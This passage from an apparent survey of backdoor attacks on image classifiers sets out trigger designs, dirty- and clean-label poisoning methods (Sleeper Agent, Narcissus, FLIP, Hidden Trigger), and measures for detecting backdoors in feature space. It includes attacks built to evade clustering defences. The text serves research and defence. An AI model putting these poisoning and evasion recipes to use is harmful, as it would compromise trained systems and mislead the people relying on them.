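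The attacker then gives the encoded images the target label. The victim trains as usual, and the classifier learns to associate the hidden string with that label. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025), which later used the same technique against models inside phone apps, writes the trigger as

T(x) = x + G(x),

where G(x) is faint noise that depends on the image. Our pixel might go from 120 to 122 in one picture, while a pixel of the same brightness in another picture goes to 119.

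### Objects in front of a camera

To use a warp or a hidden string, the attacker normally has to edit the image file before the model receives it, but a physical object can be worn instead. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* tested this with reading glasses and sunglasses, photographing five people from five angles in each pair. Adding glasses digitally to training images was not enough, so the training set also needed real photographs of other people wearing them. With 20 such photographs and 20 edited images, the sunglasses triggered the backdoor in every photo of two people. For the other three, the success rate stayed below 100% even with 200 poisoned images.

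Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, ran a larger test with 3,205 photographs they took of ten volunteers. In 535 there was no trigger, and in the rest the volunteer wore one of seven objects: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. They fine-tuned three face-recognition networks on these photographs, giving the poisoned ones a false label. Each volunteer was the target class in turn. The poisoning rate was 25%, only about 140 images in such a small training set.

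| Trigger | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| White tape | 98% | 81% | 95% |
| Earrings | 69% | 85% | 58% |

The dots and tattoos, which the table leaves out, succeeded at least 95% of the time. The earrings did worst on two of the three networks. On DenseNet they reached 85%, but clean accuracy fell to 63%. Wenger and colleagues traced the failure to the earrings' position, because face-recognition networks rely mostly on the middle of the face and little on its edges. They also found that a network poisoned with digitally added objects would respond to the real object, a better result for attackers than the earlier one with glasses. Four well-known defences did not perform as expected against these backdoors.

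The study showed that everyday objects can work as triggers, but it used ten people and high poisoning rates, so it could not show how easily they work. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) presents a method for identifying which object activates a compromised network. The correct object, such as green sunglasses or a red hat, was among the method's top five guesses 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a brute-force search.

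The main obstacle for attackers was the labour of taking photographs. Some semantic triggers avoid this by using features already in the data, such as the green cars in the federated attack of Bagdasaryan and colleagues. Li and colleagues point out in their survey that such an attacker never has to edit an image. The attacker selects images that already contain the feature, so T(x; τ) is not needed, but the dataset limits how many suitable images there are.

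In *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) automated the choice and insertion of trigger objects. Their attack, VSSC, uses a language model to suggest objects that would look natural in the dataset's pictures, an image-editing model to add the chosen object to each picture, and a third model to check the result. For a set of dog photographs, one trigger was a red flower whose position, size and shape varied from picture to picture.

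Wang and colleagues compared VSSC with eight other attacks at a poisoning rate of 5%, printing the triggered test images and photographing the prints. VSSC's red flower trigger still worked 97.62% of the time. The success rate fell from 99.57% to zero for a BadNets patch and from 99.43% to zero for the steganographic trigger. The Input-Aware trigger also fell to zero. Visibility alone is evidently not enough for a trigger to survive printing. A likely explanation, given in the survey by Li and colleagues, is that rotation and shrinking change the position and appearance of a trigger that the network has learned in only one form.

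The percentages for the photographed prints may be imprecise, because the test set seems to have had only 42 pictures (every percentage is a multiple of 1/42). WaNet's 76% success rate on the prints is also hard to interpret, because the network was barely usable, with a clean accuracy of only 33%. Nguyen and Tran had reported a 96% success rate and 98% clean accuracy for WaNet after photographing 100 images on a screen. BppAttack's near-perfect results did not carry over to every network. On VGG19, a common network design, its success rate was 25% for pictures of dogs and 10% for pictures of food, even before printing.

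VSSC was less reliable with real objects. On 100 photographs per object, it succeeded 59% to 68% of the time at a 5% poisoning rate and 81% to 100% at 30%. However, the attacker did not have to photograph anything for the training set, which contained only edited pictures.

### Four values, several properties

The four-value axis is flawed because its values overlap. Glasses, for example, are a patch because they cover a limited group of pixels, and a semantic trigger because they are an everyday accessory. Abbasi and colleagues list the 2017 glasses attack under both headings. They list the same paper's blended images under both "blended" and "transformation", so the paper appears under all four values. The steganographic and frequency attacks also appear under two values.

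This happens because each value describes a different property of the trigger. "Patch" refers to how much of the image changes, "invisible" to whether a person would notice, "semantic" to whether the trigger has a natural meaning in the scene, and "transformation" to the operation that produces it. The axis has no value for whether the trigger depends on the image, which Abbasi and colleagues record under representation.

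Chang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Hypnopaedia-Aware Machine Unlearning via Psychometrics of Artificial Mental Imagery*, a paper on removing backdoors, separate these questions:

- Space: does the attacker apply the trigger to a digital image or in the physical world?
- Visibility: can people see it?
- Genericity: is it the same for every image or specific to each?
- Optimality: is it an arbitrary pattern, or did the attacker optimise it to make the attack succeed?
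- Semanticity: does it belong to the content of the scene, or is it independent of it?

The sixth item on their list, whether all triggered images get the same answer, concerns the output rather than the trigger. The 2020 survey by Li and colleagues already included most of these distinctions. Some recent classifications are much coarser. The review *Backdoor Attack and Defense on Deep Learning* (2026), for example, divides attacks only into sample-agnostic and sample-specific ones.

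The table describes each trigger in this section by the five properties. The last column adds the area of the image that the trigger changes, which is not one of the five properties but is the main difference between a patch and a blend.

| Trigger | Space | Visibility | Genericity | Optimality | Semanticity | Area changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets square | Digital or physical | Visible | Generic | Arbitrary | Independent | Small patch |
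| Blended cartoon | Digital | Depends on blend ratio | Generic | Arbitrary | Independent | Whole image |
| FTrojan | Digital | Faint, but visible in the spectrum | Generic | Arbitrary | Independent | Large area |
| WaNet | Digital | Hard to see | Debatable | Arbitrary | Independent | Whole image |
| BppAttack | Digital | Hard to see | Debatable | Arbitrary | Independent | Whole image |
| Reflection | Digital | Often visible | Varied | Selected in trial attacks | Fits the scene | Large area |
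| Input-Aware | Digital | Visible | Specific | Optimised | Independent | Masked area |
| Steganographic | Digital | Hard to see | Specific | Optimised to stay hidden | Independent | Whole image |
| Worn sunglasses | Physical | Visible | Generic | Arbitrary | Part of the scene | Part of the face |
| VSSC | Digital or physical | Visible | Specific | Selected automatically | Part of the scene | Part of the scene |

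Whether a trigger is sample-specific is the hardest property to settle. Under the definition in the steganography paper, an attack is sample-specific if no two images contain the same trigger. WaNet meets this definition if "trigger" means the change in pixel values, which differs for every image, and Wang and colleagues classify it that way. WaNet does not meet it if "trigger" means the warping field, which is the same for every image. The same applies to BppAttack, whose rounding rule is also fixed. Refool's reflections vary, but the attacker picks them at random instead of computing them from the image. Nguyen and Tran's non-reusability test is stricter, and anyone with the model can run it.

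Triggers vary in how visible they are, which researchers measure with viewing tests or image-distortion scores. Both visibility and space can change between training and use. In one version of the 2017 glasses attack, the attacker blended purple sunglasses into 57 training photographs at a ratio of 0.2, which made them hard to notice, and then used them at full strength, with a success rate above 90%. With black-framed glasses of the largest size, the same number of photographs gave a success rate of only 7.25%. A trigger whose visibility changes in this way needs two entries for visibility, one for the training images and one for the images that activate the backdoor.

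## Labelling: whether the poisoned images carry wrong labels

An attacker who poisons training data must choose which images to poison, whatever the trigger. Dirty-label attackers take images from other classes and relabel them as the target class t, whereas clean-label attackers usually take images that already belong to t, as *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) describes. In both cases the victim trains on pairs (T(x; τ), t). The only difference is whether x actually belongs to t, but this strongly affects what the network learns.

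### Why a false label makes the trigger easy to learn

Suppose the target class is "airplane". If the attacker puts a patch on a truck and labels it "airplane", nothing in the picture except the patch predicts the label, so the network has to learn the patch. If the attacker puts the same patch on a real airplane, the wings and the sky already predict the label, and the network can ignore the patch.

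Training adjusts a network most strongly on the images it gets most wrong. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to an image's label, and the gradient on that label's score has magnitude 1 − p. Suppose a patched airplane and a patched truck are both labelled "airplane", and a half-trained network gives that label a probability of 0.95 for the airplane and 0.05 for the truck. The truck's gradient is then 19 times as large (0.95 against 0.05), and training on the truck keeps adjusting the network until it responds to the patch.

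*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* restricted the BadNets recipe to images of the target class in CIFAR-10, so the labels were correct. Even with 1,250 patched images, a quarter of the class, the success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten target classes. With false labels, about 75 images were enough for a very effective attack.

*Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) compared the two more closely, using 25 poisoned CIFAR-10 images in each case. The BadNets trigger succeeded 88.12% of the time with false labels and 2.60% with true ones. For a blended trigger, the rates were 77.99% and 1.40%. But with 50 poisoned images in Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes, the BadNets trigger succeeded less than 0.5% of the time with either kind of label.

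Attackers have two reasons to accept this handicap. First, people can spot false labels. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* describes a simple check in which the defender trains a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and uses it to find the training images whose labels look least likely. When 100 of 50,000 training images were poisoned, the 300 most suspicious included about 20 of the poisoned ones, and their labels were plainly wrong. Second, as *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) points out, a dirty-label attacker needs access to the labelling process, which someone who posts pictures online for others to collect and label does not have.

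### Making the ordinary content harder to use

The remedy in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* is to damage an image's ordinary content before adding the trigger, but so mildly that the label still looks right. One method uses adversarial examples. The attacker takes an image x of the target class and looks for a nearby image x′ that a separately trained network finds as hard as possible to classify correctly:

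maximise over x′: ℓ( f(x′), y ), with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The adversarial method uses a limit, ε, to keep the change to the picture small. The other method uses a generative network to move the picture slightly towards another class, for example from a frog towards a horse. The adversarial method worked better. With 75 altered images, it achieved a success rate above 50% for half of the target classes.

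Measurements during training support the explanation. The network's loss was low on the poisoned images but stayed high on the same images without the trigger, so the network had not learned to recognise them by their content. When the attacker poisoned all 5,000 images of the target class, the network relied on the trigger so completely that it misclassified clean images of that class.

Adding a little random noise to the images usually helped the attack, but adding a lot made it fail, so making the images hard to recognise is not enough. Heavy noise probably fails because it wipes out the content, so the network learns to use the trigger only when the image has no other useful features. At test time, the trigger has to outweigh the features of a clearly visible truck. Adversarial changes prepare the network for this by adding features of a wrong class, which the trigger also has to outweigh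 during training.

Larger changes made the attack stronger but the labels less believable, so whether an attack is clean-label can be a matter of degree. The paper's limit, an ε of 300, corresponds to a change of about 5 brightness levels out of 255 if spread evenly over the image. All the images inspected at that limit still matched their labels.

### Feature collision

Another way to poison correctly labelled images comes from an attack that has no trigger. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, wanted a network to misclassify one chosen test image, v. Say v is a photograph of a fish and the attacker wants the answer "dog". The attacker starts from a photograph b of a dog and computes a poisoned image x:

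minimise over x: ‖φ(x) − φ(v)‖² + β × ‖x − b‖².

Here φ(x) is the image's feature vector, the activations of the network's next-to-last layer. The first term is small when the network's features for the poisoned image are close to those for the fish. The second is small when its pixels are close to those of the dog, so that a person will label it "dog". The number β sets the balance between the two, and a larger β keeps the picture closer to the dog. (Shafahi and colleagues call v the "target" and the dog's class the "base class", but in backdoor papers "dog" would be the target class.)

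The two images now "collide" in feature space, where they lie at almost the same point. Training on the poisoned image with its correct label, "dog", moves the class boundary so that this point falls on the dog side. The model then classifies the fish as a dog too.

Shafahi and colleagues tried this on a pre-trained network, retraining only its last layer to separate dogs from fish. They ran the attack 1,099 times, each with a different v and a single poisoned image, and it always succeeded. Overall accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points on average. This was an easy case because the last layer had more adjustable weights (2,048) than there were training images (1,801), so the network could fit every image, including the poisoned one.

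The attack was much harder when Shafahi and colleagues retrained all the layers. Retraining changed the early layers, which moved the poisoned image back among the other images of its class, and the boundary hardly moved. They needed about 50 poisoned images, each with a faint copy of v mixed in, to reach success rates of up to 60%.

Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, turned this method into a backdoor by replacing the single image v with images that carry a trigger:

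minimise over x: ‖φ(x) − φ(T(s; τ))‖², with no pixel of x more than 16 levels away from b.

The image s comes from the source class, whose images the attacker wants misclassified, and b comes from the target class. The attacker makes many poisoned images at once, varying s and the patch's position, so that together they represent triggered images in general. The patch never appears in the training set, and the attacker reveals it only when using the backdoor.

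Saha and colleagues tested the attack on ten pairs of ImageNet classes, adding 100 poisoned images to 800 clean ones of the target class. Accuracy on source images with the patch fell from 98.7% to 43.7%, while accuracy on clean images stayed at 98.2%. BadNets, which uses visible patches and false labels, lowered accuracy on patched images to 42.4% in the same set-up, so using correct labels made the attack only slightly less effective.

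However, the attacker knew the victim's pre-trained network, and the victim retrained only its last layer, so the features that the attacker had matched did not change. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) repeated the attack on networks trained from scratch, whose features are not fixed in advance. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the repeated attack's average success rate was 4.09%. The label-consistent attack did no better, at 3.66%, although Souri and colleagues had made its patch fainter to keep every change within 16 levels.

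### Matching gradients

Sleeper Agent, the attack that Souri and colleagues proposed, aims at the training process itself. A gradient is the direction in which a training step moves the parameters. The attacker would like the victim to train on triggered images of the source class with the target label, which would give a gradient g_adv. The victim will never train on such images, so the attacker makes small changes to correctly labelled images until their gradient, g_train, points the same way:

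minimise 1 − (g_train · g_adv) / (‖g_train‖ × ‖g_adv‖).

This quantity is 0 when the two gradients point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. When it is close to 0, each training step on the altered images also moves the network towards the backdoor. As in the Hidden Trigger attack, the training images never contain the patch.

The attacker has to compute the gradients on a surrogate, a stand-in for the victim's network. Gradients change during training, so Souri and colleagues retrained the surrogate several times while making the poisoned images. They also chose to poison the images with the largest gradients, which influence training most. With 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, these two steps raised the attack's success rate on ResNet-18 from 33.95% to 85.27%. The full attack reached 24.71% with only 50 poisoned images, and 44% on ImageNet with 0.05% of the images poisoned.

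These figures assume that the attacker knows the design of the victim's network. When the poisoned images were computed on a single ResNet-18, the attack succeeded only about 30% of the time on two other designs. Using several surrogate networks of different designs raised this rate considerably. The backdoor works only on images from the chosen source class, and success varied widely from one pair of classes to another.

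### A trigger that resembles the target class

The trigger in these attacks is an arbitrary pattern, and the attacker alters the images to make the network learn it. Zeng and colleagues instead designed a trigger that is easy to learn. Their attack, Narcissus, computes a faint pattern δ that makes images of the target class look even more typical of it:

minimise over δ: sum of ℓ( f_s(x + δ), t ) over the attacker's images x of the target class,

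where f_s is a surrogate. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* the attacker makes target-class images harder to classify, while in Narcissus the attacker makes them easier. The network learns the pattern because it behaves like a strong natural feature of the class. At test time the attacker adds the pattern to images of other classes at three times its training strength, which is still at most 48 levels per pixel.

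Narcissus requires the attacker to have far less information than the other clean-label attacks, which also need images from the non-target classes. Zeng and colleagues trained the surrogate model on a different dataset and then briefly on images of the target class. With 25 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, Narcissus succeeded 97.36% of the time, compared with 3.21% for the label-consistent attack and 6% for Sleeper Agent. On PubFig, a set of celebrity photographs, it succeeded 99.89% of the time with three poisoned images.

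*Checkerboard* (2026) computes its trigger from a formula, so the attacker needs no surrogate model or data to design it. It reports higher success rates than earlier clean-label attacks that make only small changes to the images.

### Clean labels without feature collision, and the reverse

Abbasi and colleagues call the second category on their labelling axis "clean-label / feature-collision", which combines a property of the training data with one technique for exploiting it. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) is clearer because it lists feature collision as one of three ways to build a clean-label backdoor. The other two are designing a strong trigger, as in Narcissus, and suppressing the image's ordinary features, as in the label-consistent attack.

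Feature collision can also occur without a backdoor. Poison Frogs has no trigger, so it is targeted poisoning, although Abbasi and colleagues include it in their survey of backdoor attacks. Shafahi and colleagues may have encouraged the confusion by writing that the chosen image gains a "backdoor" into the other class, but they also criticise backdoor attacks for having to modify images at test time. Abbasi and colleagues list two later attacks under the same value, MetaPoison and the one in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019). Souri and colleagues classify both as targeted poisoning.

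The survey *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks* (Yasur, Lederer and colleagues, 2026) offers a more useful division. It sorts 18 methods into trigger-containing and trigger-free attacks, and then by mechanism. If these terms refer to the poisoned training images, the label-consistent attack and Narcissus are trigger-containing, while Hidden Trigger and Sleeper Agent are trigger-free. A defender who searches the training set for a repeated pattern could then find the first two but not the others.

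"Trigger-free" in this sense differs from "triggerless", which *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) uses for attacks on unmodified test images. Poison Frogs is triggerless because it never uses a trigger, even at test time.

### False labels on untouched images

Dirty-label attackers normally alter an image and falsify its label, but they only need to falsify the label if the trigger already occurs in the data. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attack on federated learning, for example, the trigger is green cars. Jha and colleagues cite a similar attack on networks that identify several objects in one image, where the trigger is a particular combination of objects.

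FLIP, the attack that Jha and colleagues introduced, is more surprising because no training image contains the trigger. They had two situations in mind. In one, paid crowd workers label the images. In the other, called distillation, a "student" network learns from the answers of a "teacher" network that someone else supplied. FLIP has three steps:

- Train several networks on conventionally poisoned images, with triggers and false labels, and record how their parameters change.
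- Search for labels for the clean images that would change the parameters in the same way.
- Falsify the labels of the images for which this search most strongly favours a wrong class, and leave the rest alone.

For the second step, let θ be the parameters at some point in training, θ_p the parameters after one step on the conventionally poisoned images, and θ_c the parameters after one step on the same images without the trigger but with the new labels. The search minimises

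‖θ_p − θ_c‖² / ‖θ_p − θ‖².

The idea is similar to Sleeper Agent's, except that the attacker imitates the effect of training on triggered images by changing labels instead of pixels.

In the main experiment, FLIP was used to make a ResNet-32 classify CIFAR-10 trucks as deer. With a faint wave pattern as the trigger and 1,000 false labels, 2% of the total, the attack succeeded 99.4% of the time, and clean accuracy fell from 92.38% to 90.68%. With a trigger of three altered pixels and the same number of false labels, it succeeded only 21.2% of the time. Planting the wave-pattern backdoor by labelling random trucks as deer took roughly ten times as many false labels as FLIP. Picking the images that most resembled the trigger was no better than picking at random, so it is not obvious why FLIP's choices work.

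Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, reproduced the result for the wave pattern but not for a trigger made of small corner patches. With 1,500 false labels, the corner trigger succeeded 32.4% of the time, compared with the published 99.9%. Their version changed nine pixels, whereas Jha and colleagues put a nine-pixel patch in each of the four corners. This may explain some of the difference.

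A version of FLIP that supplies probabilities instead of single labels transferred a backdoor to a student through distillation, which had seemed a safe way to use a suspect teacher. When Jha and colleagues instead trained a student on clean images with the answers of an ordinary backdoored teacher, the attack success rate fell from 99.9% to 0.2%.

FLIP does not quite fit the usual definition of a dirty-label attack, and not only because its images are clean. Dey and Islam counted the false labels in one set of 1,500 meant to turn trucks into deer, and only 1,209 of them were "deer". Two values cannot describe all these cases, but a few yes-or-no questions can:

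| Attack | Are training images altered? | Are labels false? | Do training images show the trigger? | Is there a trigger at test time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Label-consistent | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Narcissus | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden Trigger | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Sleeper Agent | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Green cars labelled as birds | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
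| FLIP | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Poison Frogs | Yes | No | No trigger exists | No |

### How many images a clean-label attacker can alter

An attacker who can alter only images of the target class soon runs out of them. If a dataset has K classes of equal size, the poisoning rate cannot exceed 1/K:

| Dataset | Classes | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 1% (500 of 50,000 images) |
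| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 0.5% |
| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 | About 0.1% |

Dirty-label attackers do not face this limit because they can relabel images from every other class. A 5% poisoning rate on CIFAR-100 means 2,500 images, five times as many as the target class contains.

The practical limit is lower still, since the network needs some clean images of the target class to learn to recognise that class without the trigger. Overall accuracy may not reveal the damage, because a network that misclassified every image of one CIFAR-100 class would lose at most one percentage point. Zeng and colleagues therefore recommend reporting clean accuracy for the target class separately. Readers also have to check whether a quoted poisoning rate is a share of the target class or of the whole training set. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, a rate of 6% means 6% of the target class, or 0.6% of CIFAR-10.

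Sleeper Agent can avoid the ceiling because correctly labelled images of any class can produce a suitable gradient. When Souri and colleagues poisoned images from all the CIFAR-10 classes, the attack succeeded 41.90% of the time with 1% of the training set poisoned and 66.51% with 3%. Poisoning only target-class images worked better, with a success rate of 85.27% at 1%.

Clean-label attacks can succeed less often than dirty-label ones even before they have altered every image in the target class. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.3% of the CIFAR-100 training set, or 150 images. They measured a success rate of 99.8% for BadNets, a dirty-label attack, and 33.1% for Narcissus, a clean-label attack that had altered 30% of the target class. Narcissus reached 70.9% when it altered 70% of the class. On Tiny-ImageNet, however, Narcissus did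 slightly better than BadNets at the same 0.3% rate. Dao, Doan and Wong (2026), in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, also report clean-label attacks that outperformed dirty-label ones in difficult tests with physical objects as triggers.

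## Representation: how the model stores the backdoor

Injection stage, trigger type and labelling describe what an attacker does, while representation describes how the network encodes the backdoor once the attack has worked. An attacker who edits weights by hand can choose this encoding directly, but one who only supplies poisoned images cannot, because the victim's training determines how the network links the trigger to the target class. To classify an attack by representation, researchers have to train a network and measure how it encodes the backdoor.

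### Feature space and channels

Most classifiers in backdoor research are convolutional networks. Each layer slides a set of small filters across its input. Each filter outputs a grid of numbers, called a channel, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. The pattern may be an edge in an early layer and something closer to a wheel or a wing in a later one. Some authors, including Xu and Koffas, call a channel a neuron.

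ResNet-18 has 512 channels in its last convolutional layer. The network averages each channel over its grid, which leaves 512 numbers per image. These numbers form the feature vector φ(x), so every image is a point in a 512-dimensional feature space. The final layer then computes a score for each class c:

score(c) = w_c · φ(x) + b_c,

where w_c is a list of 512 weights and b_c is a constant. The highest score determines the answer, so each class has a region of feature space in which its score is the highest. Any successful trigger moves images into the target class's region. Attacks can differ in where in that region the images end up and in which channels move them there.

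### The four values

Abbasi and colleagues give the axis four values:

- Instance-specific: the backdoor responds to a signal that differs from image to image, as in the Input-Aware and steganographic attacks.
- Class-level: triggered images of many kinds move to the target class's part of feature space. The examples are BadNets and blended triggers.
- Neuron or parameter hijacking: the attacker changes weights directly, or inserts a small subnetwork that responds to the trigger. Bit flips belong here.
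- Distributed: the trigger's effect spreads over several layers, as the survey says of WaNet and the frequency attacks.

Two of these values largely repeat other axes. The survey briefly defines "instance-specific" as meaning that the trigger depends on the content of the input, which concerns the trigger. It defines hijacking as direct manipulation of weights, which concerns how the attacker inserted the backdoor. Neither definition describes the internals of the finished network.

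More than one value can apply to the same attack. Abbasi and colleagues list BadEncoder, an attack on pre-trained encoders, as both instance-specific and hijacking. But "class-level" would describe it at least as well, because its triggered images have the same features as a reference image from the target class.

### Three measures

The silhouette score shows whether two groups of points, here the features of poisoned and clean images, form separate clusters. For one point, let a be its average distance to the other points in its own group and b its average distance to the points in the other group. Its score is

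s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

and the score of the whole set is the average over all points. If a poisoned image lies at an average distance of 2 from the other poisoned images and 4 from the clean ones, it scores (4 − 2) / 4 = 0.5. A score near 1 means tight, well-separated clusters, and a score near 0 means that the groups overlap.

The other two measures concern single channels. They come from Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, who wanted to find the channels that carry a backdoor. The trigger-activated change, or TAC, is the average difference that the trigger makes to a channel's output:

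TAC_k = average over images x of ‖F_k(x) − F_k(T(x))‖,

where F_k(x) is the output of channel k for image x.

A channel's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify any change to the image. This is hard to compute exactly, so Zheng and colleagues use an upper bound. For a channel in layer l, the bound is

‖w_k‖ × σ(W₁) × σ(W₂) × … × σ(W_{l−1}),

where w_k stands for the channel's own weights and σ(W_i) is the largest factor by which layer i can stretch its input.

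A toy example shows how TAC and the bound are related. The images have two pixels and the model has a single layer with three channels, so the bound is just ‖w_k‖. The trigger raises the second pixel from 0 to 1 and leaves the first unchanged.

| Channel | Weights | Lipschitz bound | TAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0.8 |
| B | (0, 5) | 5 | 5 |
| C | (5, 0) | 5 | 0 |

Channel B behaves like a backdoor channel, and its large weights make it detectable. Channel C has the same bound but does not respond to the trigger. It may be an ordinary channel that the network needs, and a defender who deleted every channel with a bound of 5 would remove it too.

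The measures also require different information. Anyone with the model file can compute the bound. TAC requires the trigger, and the silhouette score requires knowing which training images are poisoned, so both are mainly tools for researchers.

Zheng and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the BadNets attack and plotted each channel's bound against its TAC. The two were strongly correlated. A few channels in some layers had an extremely high TAC, and most of these also had unusually high bounds.

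The bound is less useful for telling a backdoored network from a clean one. Tajalli and colleagues recorded the highest bound in each network they trained. On CIFAR-10 it was 6.59 with BadNets and 6.09 without a backdoor. On CIFAR-100 the backdoored network had the lower value, 4.64 against 4.92. When they retrained four attacks with different random seeds, the bound typically varied by about 17%, more than either gap.

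Measurements can also contradict a classification based on the trigger. Xu and Koffas removed the channels with outlying bounds from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a WaNet backdoor. The attack success rate fell from 99.37% to 2.12%, while clean accuracy fell only from 93.60% to 91.53%. A few channels evidently carried most of this backdoor, although Abbasi and colleagues classify WaNet as distributed. The same procedure left WaNet's success rate at 99.78% on a 200-class subset of ImageNet with InceptionNeXt, a newer network design. That backdoor may have been more spread out, or the procedure may suit the newer design less well.

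### Separate clusters within one class

The survey by Abbasi and colleagues contradicts itself about class-level attacks. It says that the features of triggered images collapse into those of the target class, which makes the two hard to separate by clustering, and it gives BadNets, a dirty-label patch attack, as an example. Elsewhere it says that dirty-label attacks are often the easiest kind to detect with clustering and similar filters, and it recommends such filters against many patch attacks.

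The measurements support the recommendation. For BadNets on CIFAR-10 at a 5% poisoning rate, Tajalli and colleagues report a silhouette score of 0.507, which means clearly separate clusters. They computed it on a two-dimensional t-SNE map of the features. t-SNE keeps neighbouring points together but distorts distances, so the score is only a rough measure of how separate the clusters are.

The same study tests the collapse more directly with a second measure. For each original class, it adds the spread of the triggered images to the spread of genuine target-class images, then divides the sum by the distance between the two groups' centres. The average for BadNets was 0.574, so the centres were typically about 1.7 times as far apart as the two spreads added together.

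Qi and colleagues found the same pattern for a range of poisoning attacks. The poisoned and clean images of the target class formed two clusters in feature space, while every other class formed one. Many defences rely on this pattern, and Qi and colleagues call the assumption that it will appear "latent separability" (latent space is another name for feature space).

Two explanations have been proposed for why a backdoored network represents truck images that carry the trigger and are labelled "airplane" differently from real airplanes. The first is that the network learns the trigger separately, as a shortcut to the label, so it doesn't need to represent the two groups alike. The second is that the trigger has to outweigh all the truck features in the image, so the network learns an excessively strong signal for it. Real airplanes lack this signal, which therefore separates the poisoned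 images from them.

The idea of a collapse probably comes from confusing the region of feature space that the model assigns to a class with the cluster of that class's genuine images. Suppose the "airplane" score is the sum of two features, one for wings and one for the patch. A real airplane with features (10, 0) and a patched truck with features (0, 10) both score 10, but they are far apart in feature space, so a clustering method would easily separate them.

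"Class-level" therefore needs a stricter definition than "triggered images enter the target class's region", because that is true of every successful attack with a target class. A stricter definition could require triggered images to lie among the genuine images of that class, but BadNets does not meet that requirement in these experiments.

The degree of separation also depends on the network and the data, so a table that gives each attack one fixed value for representation will be wrong for some backdoored networks. At the same 5% rate on CIFAR-10, BadNets had a silhouette score of 0.515 on VGG16, another convolutional network, but only 0.263 on a small vision transformer, although the attack succeeded 100% of the time on both. The blended trigger scored 0.473 on CIFAR-10 and 0.022 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with success rates of about 99% or more on each.

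### Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch

Earlier attackers had reduced the separation by adding a penalty to the training loss. Qi and colleagues wanted to know whether a poisoner with no control of training could do the same. They designed two attacks, Adap-Blend, which uses a blended image as its trigger, and Adap-Patch, which uses patches. Both follow the same recipe:

- Pick images from all classes and add a weakened version of the trigger to each, for example one part of the pattern, with different parts on different images.
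- Give each of these images the target label with probability 1 − η, and leave its correct label in place with probability η.
- At test time, use the complete trigger.

The triggered images with correct labels stop the network from relying on the trigger alone. A truck with part of the trigger is sometimes labelled "airplane" and sometimes "truck", so the network can fit both labels only by combining the trigger with other details of the picture. The features of poisoned images then mix the trigger with ordinary content. Using different parts of the trigger should also scatter these features, so that they do not form a separate cluster.

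The correct labels also weaken the backdoor. The complete trigger is meant to compensate by giving the network a stronger signal than any training image did.

Tajalli and colleagues found that the design worked on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 0.3%. The silhouette score was 0.050 for Adap-Patch and 0.149 for Adap-Blend, compared with 0.355 for BadNets at the same rate. Adap-Patch succeeded 92.2% of the time and Adap-Blend 87.9%. Tajalli and colleagues then retrained Adap-Patch 14 times with other random seeds and target classes. Its score stayed between 0.02 and 0.20, so the low separation was not limited to one run.

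The attacks are fragile, though. At a 5% poisoning rate on the same dataset, Adap-Patch succeeded only 30.1% of the time and Adap-Blend 53.9%. Poisoning more images normally strengthens a backdoor, but here it also adds more triggered images with correct labels, which may explain the drop. On CIFAR-100 at 0.3%, Adap-Patch had a silhouette score of just 0.058, but its success rate was only 2.98%. The low score is not evidence of a well-hidden backdoor, because the network had hardly learned one.

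### One channel or many

DFBA is the most concentrated design because it edits only one channel in each layer except the last. These edits leave very large traces. On CIFAR-10, Tajalli and colleagues measured a highest TAC of 413 in the final convolutional layer, compared with 3.90 for BadNets, and a highest Lipschitz bound of 17.8.

These figures are maximums. An average would hide most of the effect, because a TAC of 413 in one of 512 channels adds only 0.8 to the mean. The silhouette score that Tajalli and colleagues use does not apply to DFBA, since the attack has no poisoned training images.

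DFBA also shows that "distributed" is ambiguous. Its backdoor is distributed in the sense that its path runs through nearly the whole depth of the network, but the path occupies only one channel in each layer it crosses. For a defender trying to remove the backdoor, the number of channels it occupies per layer is probably more useful to know than the number of layers it spans.

Ordinary poisoning also tends to produce a few prominent channels, without the attacker intending it. Xu and Koffas tested this on ten earlier attacks by zeroing the weights of every channel whose TAC exceeded a threshold. For each attack, they found a threshold that removed the backdoor and kept clean accuracy high.

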